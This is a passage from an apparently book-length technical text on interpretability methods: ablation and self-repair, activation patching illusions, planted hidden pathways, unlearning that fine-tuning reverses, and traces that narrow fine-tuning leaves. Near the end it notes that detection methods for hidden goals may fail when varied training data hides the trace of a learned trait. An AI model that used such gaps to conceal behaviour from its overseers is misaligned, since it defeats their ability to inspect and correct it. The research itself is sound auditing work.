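Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so makes spare parts useful. "The Hydra Effect" found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, though dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2.

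### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair for the right next token as

self-repair = change in logit - change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.

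On a million tokens of text, Pythia-1B (1 billion parameters) partly made up for the loss of many of its later heads, and the same pattern appeared in other model families and sizes. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to more than enough to make up for the missing head, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

Even heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed self-repair. The attention and MLP parts of each layer work side by side in this model, so no other head or MLP can respond to a change in a last-layer head. The only remaining step that can respond is the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a scale S, proportional to the stream's length, before the network computes the logits. If an ablation shortens the stream, the scale falls to S' and everything left in the stream counts for more:

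change in logit = (S/S' - 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 - 1.02 × 0.5 = -0.21 instead of -0.5. More than half of the expected drop has disappeared, although no other component has changed its output.

Ablating a head with a strong direct effect usually shortens the residual stream, because such a head tends to write in the same direction as other components. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm scale fell on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect had been to raise it.

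On average across many layers, this rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because the percentages for single tokens can be extreme and had to be clipped to between 0 and 100.

They also traced part of the MLP response to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the responsible neurons change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

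Some self-repair is therefore a by-product of normalisation or of erasure that the network does anyway. Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative account, in which each layer reduces the error in the answer built up so far in the residual stream. If one head does not make its usual contribution, a signal of the remaining error stays in the stream, and a later head responds to it. This fits the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which also move names in ordinary text. When the researchers gave these backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began moving names on the indirect-object task too. However, previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such backups, though this is only an informal observation.

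A small ablation effect thus shows that the network can work without a component under that ablation, but the component may still contribute in a normal run. To check this, researchers can compare the component's direct and total effects and record how later components change after the ablation. Holding the LayerNorm scale at its original value prevents the rescaling, and path patching can block the responses of later components. If a backup is likely, researchers can ablate it together with the original component.

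Self-repair is less of a problem in the search for circuits, where the main question is whether a component matters at all. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, and these still stand out after partial repair. But a borderline component can easily end up on the wrong side of the cut-off.

The two measures can disagree even more in reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, each with 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between a component's direct contribution to the score and the effect of patching it was -0.256 in one model and -0.027 in the other. Nadaf suggests that redundant pathways compensate for the patches, but the mismatch alone cannot establish that.

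### Activations the network never produces

Self-repair mostly hides a component's real effects. An intervention can also create an effect that the component never has in normal use, by putting the network into a state that no input would produce.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues give a short proof that combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r, and two of them are at positions (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂) from the centre. A patch that keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other gives (u₁, v₂), which lies outside the disc if u₁² + v₂² > r². For example, patching (r, 0) and (0, r) in this way gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre.

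Grant and colleagues extend the proof to nearly every other shape. The exception is a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes, where combining coordinates from points inside the box always gives another point inside it. In experiments with three common methods, including distributed alignment search, they also compare natural and altered activations and find a measurable difference with each method.

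An intervention can push activations outside their natural range without causing a problem. If a patch adds a vector v to an activation h, and the next weight matrix W maps v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and the rest of the network receives the same input as it would without the patch. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless. A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after the intervention.

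They illustrate this with a network that takes four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has three units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(b - 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(a + b - c - d)

The network answers "A" if the units' total is positive and "B" otherwise. A common way to change the answer from B to A is to add the average A activation minus the average B activation, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5).

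| Activation (a, b, c, d) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Former B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Latter B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches give the expected answer, but in the fifth row that answer depends entirely on u3, which is zero for every natural input. Moving the patched activation in that row to the nearest mixture of the two natural A inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), sets u3 to zero, and the answer returns to B.

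The experiment shows that adding the vector can make the network answer "A", but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the network normally recognises A.

A patch can also have effects that do not appear on the tested inputs. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation still gives "A" when a separate context value is below 0.75, but gives "C" when that value is above 0.75. Without the patch, no context value below 1 would produce "C". Checking for such effects would require testing every context, which is rarely possible.

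### The dispute over subspace patching

A method that searches for a direction to patch may find a hidden pathway because the pathway makes the patch succeed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2 × h₂ + h₃

The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is 0 for every input, so the output normally depends on the input only through h₃. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two inputs differ in h₁, so the patch adds equal amounts to h₁ and h₂, and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched h₃. The patch works because it uses the difference in h₁, which the output ignores, to change h₂, which is normally 0.

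Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the hidden activations of MLP layer 8 that appeared to carry the position of the names. This layer sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. As a control, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

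They ran a similar test on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, where the control removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference and the share of patches that reversed the answer. The fall exceeds 100% if the wrong name has the higher logit on average after patching.

| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
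|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All hidden activations of MLP layer 8 | -8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the ignored part of the MLP direction eliminated most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect after the same change. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual-stream direction represents the names' positions and that the MLP direction is an "interpretability illusion". They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so a successful patch is poor evidence that training put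 the information in the patched layer.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Patching one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the patch's success score fell below 0.001 (out of 1) when they removed the part of the direction that the model ignores. They also showed that editing a fact by changing an MLP layer is approximately equivalent to intervening on one direction. This may explain why such edits can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

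Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They mainly objected that the control can also reject a good direction. In the copying network, h₃ carries the number, but part of the h₃ direction (0, 0, 1) does not affect the output. The part that does is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the control would classify the real route as an illusion.

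The arithmetic is right, but it leaves the visible part at its reduced length, and the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. Rescaling the visible part to that length makes the patch give 5 again. The suspect direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction, so both directions pass the control. The copying network is too simple to show how well the control works in GPT-2.

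Wu and colleagues argue that natural activations vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that captures a real variable may well include an ignored part. This seems correct, and it means that an ignored part alone is not evidence of an illusion. The stronger evidence in GPT-2 is that removing that part mostly eliminated the effect and that patching the whole layer did not reproduce it.

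They also doubt that the GPT-2 experiment found anything. The MLP direction reversed at most 4.2% of answers, while a similar study of the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca reached about 85% accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is a fairer measure, because several components share this job and three components with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer. The dispute over accuracy matters less for the factual prompts, where the patches often changed the answer.

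The two groups agree on much of the mathematics, and Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of the original paper. They differ mainly on how to describe the result. Wu and colleagues regard a pathway that only an intervention activates as a real part of the network's causal structure. That is reasonable when studying what can control the output. But researchers usually want to know where the network stores a piece of information in normal use, and a patch through a dormant pathway gives the wrong answer to that question.

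### Planting a wrong mechanism

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because nobody knows in advance which successful patches use a model's normal mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen solved this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations of four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

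A planted unit computes ReLU(p - b), where p is the activity along a direction in a later layer. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of p on any of their prompts, so the unit stays at zero and the model behaves as before. If an intervention pushes p above b, the unit changes the logits. The experimenters can then switch off the planted units and rerun the intervention. If the expected answer disappears, the intervention had produced it through the wrong mechanism.

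The main tests used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

An obvious way to detect a wrong mechanism is to measure how far the patched activation lies from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen compared this with a test that limits every MLP neuron in later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones.

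The scores below cover only successful interventions. Each score is the probability that a test rates a random success that used the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

| Test | Pathway pushes neurons outside their natural range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
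| Limiting later neurons to their range | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Moving towards natural activations, then limiting | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

The distance was often worse than chance at telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the wrong-mechanism ones tended to lie closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small shift change the decision, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. Another distance measure, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, scored between 0.28 and 0.82. Nadaf's software uses this measure to flag suspicious patches, so its flags may be unreliable.

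The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because the test measures exactly the kind of abnormal activity that these pathways produce. The right-hand column shows a harder case, in which the planted pathway works through 128 existing neurons and only their combination of values is unnatural. The variant did fairly well on the Pythia models, scoring 0.73 to 0.85, but on the pronoun task it scored 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect these cases.

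Distributed alignment search readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes came mainly through the pathways. On the verb task, where the normal signal is stronger, that share was at most about 7% in GPT-2, but it reached 47% in Pythia-6.9B and 76% in Qwen. A high score from the search is therefore weak evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists.

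Liu and Chen also looked for natural cases in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. They then forced distributed alignment search to look elsewhere by excluding the direction it would normally find and the largest components of the activations. With one component excluded, the search still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range neurons. The normal signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

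Results differed in Qwen2.5-7B, where none of the standard interventions' successes relied on out-of-range activity. With one component excluded, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task did, all from patches at the last token. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, no switch can confirm the mechanism. Self-repair adds further doubt, since later layers may respond to the limits that the test imposes.

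The low rate in the other models is also limited evidence, because the check can miss successes that work through the wrong mechanism. When Liu and Chen applied it to planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of such successes when some neurons were out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The check also examines only MLP neurons at the last token. The study does not settle the earlier dispute either, because its interventions alter the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had also expected fewer illusions than inside MLP layers.

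One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while searching for a direction. Grant and colleagues add a loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made patched activations diverge less from natural ones without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence does not rule out a hidden pathway, and Liu and Chen's distance results support this.

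Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. Without the penalty, at least 98.5% of pronoun successes in GPT-2 small came mainly through out-of-range pathways. With it, under 5% did, and the success rate fell only from 94-98% to 87-89%. When they excluded the normal signal from the search, the penalty lowered the success rate from 66% to 17% for one kind of pathway but only from 34.5% to 30% for another. At least 92% of the remaining successes still came mainly through planted pathways, so in this case the penalty reduces false successes but does not remove them.

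### Several explanations that pass the same tests

An intervention may keep a network within its natural range and still support the wrong algorithm. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Liu and Chen cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. Grant and colleagues note that this result rests on several assumptions, including that the map is allowed to be non-linear and is powerful enough.

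A small example shows how a flexible map can do this. A network receives 0, 1, 2 or 3, stores the number as a single activation h, and answers "true" if h is above 1.5. In binary, the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the answer is "true" when the first digit is 1. Suppose someone claims that the network instead computes V, which is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match, and then answers "true" if V differs from the second digit. This more roundabout algorithm also gives the right answer for all four inputs.

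The following map translates each activation into V and the second digit:

| h | V | Second digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

To swap V from input 1 into input 0, the researcher combines V = 1 with a second digit of 0. The map translates this pair back to h = 2, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The outputs match the algorithm's predictions for all 16 pairs of inputs, so the algorithm gets a perfect score. But the map computes V, and the network only compares a number with 1.5. Checking for unnatural activations would not reveal the problem, since the network normally produces every one of the patched activations.

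This construction requires different inputs to produce different activations, because otherwise the map could not distinguish them. The network must also have an activation that leads to each answer the algorithm requires, and there must be no restriction on how the map pairs activations with variables.

Researchers usually respond by restricting the map. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, and in this example a rotation cannot split the single activation h into two variables. The researcher can swap all of h or none of it, and either choice matches the algorithm on only 8 of the 16 pairs. This restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, so a rotation may miss a variable that a network stores in some other way.

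Testing the map on inputs not used to fit it also helps, because a lookup table has no entries for them. A flexible map that has learned to calculate V would still pass, but Geiger and colleagues' check on random networks can help expose it.

Restricting the map still does not guarantee a single answer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of their copying network can swap the roles of the real route and the suspect one. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x - x + x, which copies x in two ways, and regard both descriptions as legitimate. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, so the model's architecture gives some reason to prefer one description.

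The same problem affects circuits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, found that several circuits could pass the same tests in small logic-gate networks. The number that pass depends on the tests. In the three-unit network described at the start, h1 alone, h2 alone and the pair are all faithful circuits.

Only the pair also passes Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Adding h3 to the pair would violate minimality, because removing h3 never changes the output on natural inputs. Together the three criteria leave one circuit here, but in a large model researchers can test only a small fraction of the possible removals.

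Two explanations that agree on every test so far may still predict different outputs for some other intervention, and running that intervention can eliminate one of them. If they predict the same output for every possible intervention, researchers can choose whichever is easier to use.

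## Fine-tuning a network to learn what it contains

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers choose new training data and let gradient descent change the network's weights. In the experiments described so far, they kept the weights fixed or chose which ones to change. Fine-tuning can help them find out whether a network still has an ability it no longer shows, what a round of training changed inside it, or whether it can learn to work without one of its parts. Unlike self-repair, these adjustments require further training, so the resulting network differs from the one the researchers set out to study.

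### An old ability under a thin wrapper

When a fine-tuned model stops doing something, the training may have destroyed the ability or only hidden it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023) by training small transformers on strings of letters from a random grammar. One task was to count how often a given letter appears. In one version, the letter to count was a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in only 0.1%.

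They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get every answer right without counting b's at all:

answer = number of a's + 1

The tuned model did well on strings that followed this pattern and badly on strings that didn't, so it had probably learned the shortcut. It also stopped giving the right number of a's when prompted for it. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that stays largely intact.

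To test this account, the researchers looked for neurons whose removal would help the model count a's. After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at its new task. The search might find a combination that helps by chance, but deleting so few neurons is unlikely to create an ability to count. A probe could also recover the number of a's from the residual stream. The researchers saw a similar pattern in a transformer they had compiled from a program, which kept attending to the old letter after gentle fine-tuning.

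Fine-tuning did not always preserve the old ability. When the researchers used steps ten times larger on a model with little earlier training in counting b's, the probe's accuracy fell. The wrapper finding therefore applies mainly to fine-tuning with small steps, which is common in practice.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, a method they call reverse fine-tuning. Models that had practised counting b's more often in their first round of training could count a's again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while the model with little such practice took about 3,000.

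### Why fast recovery is weak evidence on its own

A model may recover an ability quickly because it never lost it, or because the task is easy to learn. Suppose two networks should output 1 when x is 1, and both output 0:

first network: y = g × a × x, with a = 1 and g = 0

second network: y = w × x, with w = 0

The first network has stored the right value in a, but the switch g blocks it, while the second network has stored nothing. If a researcher trains only g in the first network and w in the second, with a loss of (y - 1)² / 2 and a step size of 0.1, the output of each network after n steps is 1 - 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.90 after 22. The learning curves are identical even though only the first network contained the right value before training.

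The most direct control is a model that never had the ability but is otherwise as similar as possible. For the counting task, Jain and colleagues used a model that had learned to count b's but not a's. It needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's perfectly, and succeeded only with the larger step size. The slowest tuned model recovered in a third fewer steps than this control, so in that case the speed of recovery adds only modestly to the evidence from pruning.

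They ran a similar test on models trained to write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models not to write plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose original training data had no stories with twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
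|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| All six tuned models | 12% to 69% | 44% to 88% | 50% to 81% | 75% to 94% |
| The two tuned models that started at 12% | 12% | 44% and 56% | 69% and 81% | 75% and 81% |

The last row gives the fairest comparison, because the other four tuned models were still writing many twists when retraining began. The two models in that row recovered faster than the control, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so measuring only the end point would have shown no difference. The percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

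Training steps are an awkward unit for such comparisons because their number depends on the step size. Varying the number of different training examples is more informative. A researcher could train copies of the tuned model and the control on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, continue each run until its score on new examples stops rising, and plot the scores against the number of examples. If the tuned model still has the ability, a few examples may be enough to switch it on, while the control has to learn it from the examples. If the two curves coincide, the researcher cannot tell from the recovery what the tuned model had kept.

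The control should also have been trained on the same related tasks. Otherwise a tuned model might learn faster only because of its other skills. For a large language model, building such a control would mean repeating the original training without one subject, which is usually too expensive.

### Testing with facts that the training data leaves out

Researchers can avoid that expense if the ability consists of many unrelated facts. This is often true of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as facts that would help someone build a weapon. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes facts or only makes them harder to access.

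They define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has removed this fact, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from chance variation, from what they would have been if the right answer had been 1949. In the notation of information theory,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the amount of information that one gives about the other.

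Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by fine-tuning. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. They chose the facts so that knowing some would be little help in guessing the others. If the model then answers the test questions correctly, the answers must have been in its weights, because the fine-tuning data can't have supplied them.

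A variation on the two small networks shows how retraining can distinguish blocked answers from erased ones. Suppose a network stores the answer to question i in a weight w_i and outputs g × w_i, where g is a switch shared by all the questions. If unlearning sets g to 0, training on questions 1 to 4 raises g, which also restores the answer to question 5. If unlearning instead sets every w_i to 0 and leaves g at 1, the same training restores w_1 to w_4, but w_5 gets no gradient and stays at 0.

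Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tried three unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the facts, one disrupts its activations on related text (a method called RMU), and one trains it on wrong answers. They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not noticeably harmed the model's other knowledge. This rate includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 65% on questions with four options and the unlearned one scored 57.2%, the recovery rate would be 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 32.2 of 40 points, or about 80%, so the unlearning would still have left most of the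 knowledge in place.

Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years to check that training on some facts does not help with others. They trained a model that had never seen this list on four fifths of it, and the model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing. Part of the margin above guessing may come from reporting the best of several training runs. This control works well for the invented birthdays, but the study has none for the real facts, because the researchers had no copy of Llama that had never learned them. Fine-tuning on the dates of some historical events might make a model slightly better at guessing the dates of others.

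They also tested a case where they knew the information was still in the model. They trained only the first half of the model's layers on a list of birthdays, until it was 98% accurate. They then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, although the layers trained on the birthdays were unchanged. Fine-tuning on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%, about the same as the model's score on birthdays it was meant to retain.

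In another test, where the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, unlearning appeared to work for two of the three methods. Their recovery rates were below 35%, while the rate for RMU was still high. If the original model was close to 100% accurate, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so those two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is superficial and easy to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts will overestimate how well it works on older ones.

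A failure to recover the facts doesn't prove that they are gone. If each question in the small network had its own switch, training on questions 1 to 4 would leave the switch for question 5 off, and its answer would appear lost even though w_5 still held it. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation. Recovery may also fail because the researcher chose poor training settings. When testing one method designed to resist fine-tuning, Deeb and Roger searched a much wider range of settings before concluding that the model could recover fully.

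Held-out facts also cannot be used to test a general skill such as programming, because examples of a skill are not independent of each other. One alternative is to fine-tune on a different subject. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored a model's performance after unlearning with RMU or another method, LLMU. Relearning cannot easily explain this, since the data did not cover the unlearned subject. Both studies tested unlearning methods available in 2024, so their results may not hold for newer ones.

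### Concepts that return in other neurons

Fine-tuning can also show where in a network a lost ability returns when the network relearns it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained several small language models to label names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and continued training.

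In DistilBERT (66 million parameters), pruning reduced the score for labelling names from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. Retraining with two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. Before pruning, one neuron responded most strongly to an odd mixture of tokens that included "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, its top tokens were mostly related to places, such as "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues found that neurons that took over the concept had often responded to similar concepts before.

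This shows that pruning a concept's neurons does not stop a model from using other neurons for it later. It is much weaker evidence that the concept survived the pruning, because the training data contained labelled place names and the study did not include a comparison model that had never learned them. In DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters), the score fell from 0.434 to 0.385 after pruning, then rose to 0.507 with retraining. Because the score ended well above where it began, at least some of the retraining was ordinary learning.

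Lo and colleagues compared their results with random pruning. Removing random neurons from DistilGPT2 caused more damage than removing the neurons for the concept, lowering the score from 0.443 to 0.219, and the model recovered more slowly. They take the difference as a sign that models recover in a special way after losing the neurons for a concept, but a more damaged model would take longer to recover anyway. The result also suggests that the neurons most responsive to place names were not the ones DistilGPT2 needed most for the task.

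The concept's apparent movement between layers is partly a result of the scoring method, which ranks neurons against each other. Once the top half is removed, other neurons must take the highest ranks, however weakly they respond to place names.

### The same circuit before and after tuning

Researchers can also compare the inside of a model before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) does this for a task in which a model must remember which object is in which box. After reading "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on for seven boxes, the model has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B (7 billion parameters) was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were right 82% of the time.

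Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then kept the same heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Further training | Full model | The 72 heads | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
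| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a low-rank change to the weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights free to change | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads almost never gave the right answer, so the tuned models still use the original circuit. But the last column overstates how similar the circuits are, because the models had much of that accuracy before tuning. Tuning raised the full model's accuracy by 16 percentage points in both Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, but it raised the accuracy of the 72 heads by only 7 points in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B. More than half of the improvement therefore depends on heads outside the original circuit. When the researchers searched for circuits in these two models directly, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72.

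The extra heads seem to do the same jobs as the old ones. In all four models, several groups of heads pass along the correct box's position in the list. A patching experiment showed this by copying activations from a prompt that asked about the third box into one that asked about the first. The model then named the object in the second prompt's third box, even though the two prompts used different letters and objects.

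To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between models instead of between prompts. They gave the same prompt to Llama-7B and a tuned model and copied the output of selected heads from the tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the tuned model's accuracy. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped, though less.

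The two models must still use similar directions in activation space, or these patches would have failed. The patches are weaker evidence of where the improvement occurs, because the object-fetching heads come last in the circuit and their output also reflects any improvement in earlier heads. The researchers also left all the MLP layers in place, so changes in those layers may explain part of the 72 heads' better performance. The study covers only one task in one family of models.

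### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

To study a circuit, a researcher must first choose a task, but sometimes the researcher does not know what a model was fine-tuned on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves traces of that subject in its activations, even when the model processes unrelated text.

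They ran the original and the tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference between the activations in the middle layer:

δ_j = average of (tuned activation - original activation) at position j

To interpret this vector, they inserted it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model produced. They also added it to the tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. A model that had learned false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary". A model tuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

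Minder and colleagues tested 33 tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the activation-difference results to a language model acting as an investigator, which could also send five prompts to the original and tuned models. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An investigator without the activation differences succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Other language models graded the answers, and changing the grader made little difference.

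To test whether the tuned models use this vector, the researchers replaced each activation's component along δ with the one from the original model. This made the tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and it made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. The likely explanation is overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more probable whatever the input is.

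If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples greatly reduced it. With equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. The tuned models still learned the false facts, though one small Llama model learned them less well. General chat training also left little or no readable trace. A clear trace is therefore good evidence of narrow fine-tuning, but training may still have changed a model that lacks one.

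These results also limit what researchers can conclude from narrowly tuned models, which they often use as stand-ins for models with hidden goals or false beliefs. A method may detect the planted behaviour by picking up the constant bias, and could then fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour through varied training.

Another approach is to predict from the training data what a model will learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses interpretability tools to find concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in a training set. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting 5% of the training data to show a trait such as overconfidence was enough for the model to learn it. Varied data can therefore hide the trace of a behaviour without preventing a model from learning it.

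### Removing LayerNorm and letting the network adjust

Fine-tuning can also help researchers test whether a network can do without a part that it currently depends on. They remove the part, train the network further, and measure how much performance returns. The clearest example is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each attention and MLP layer and again before the logits:

LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x - μ) / σ + β

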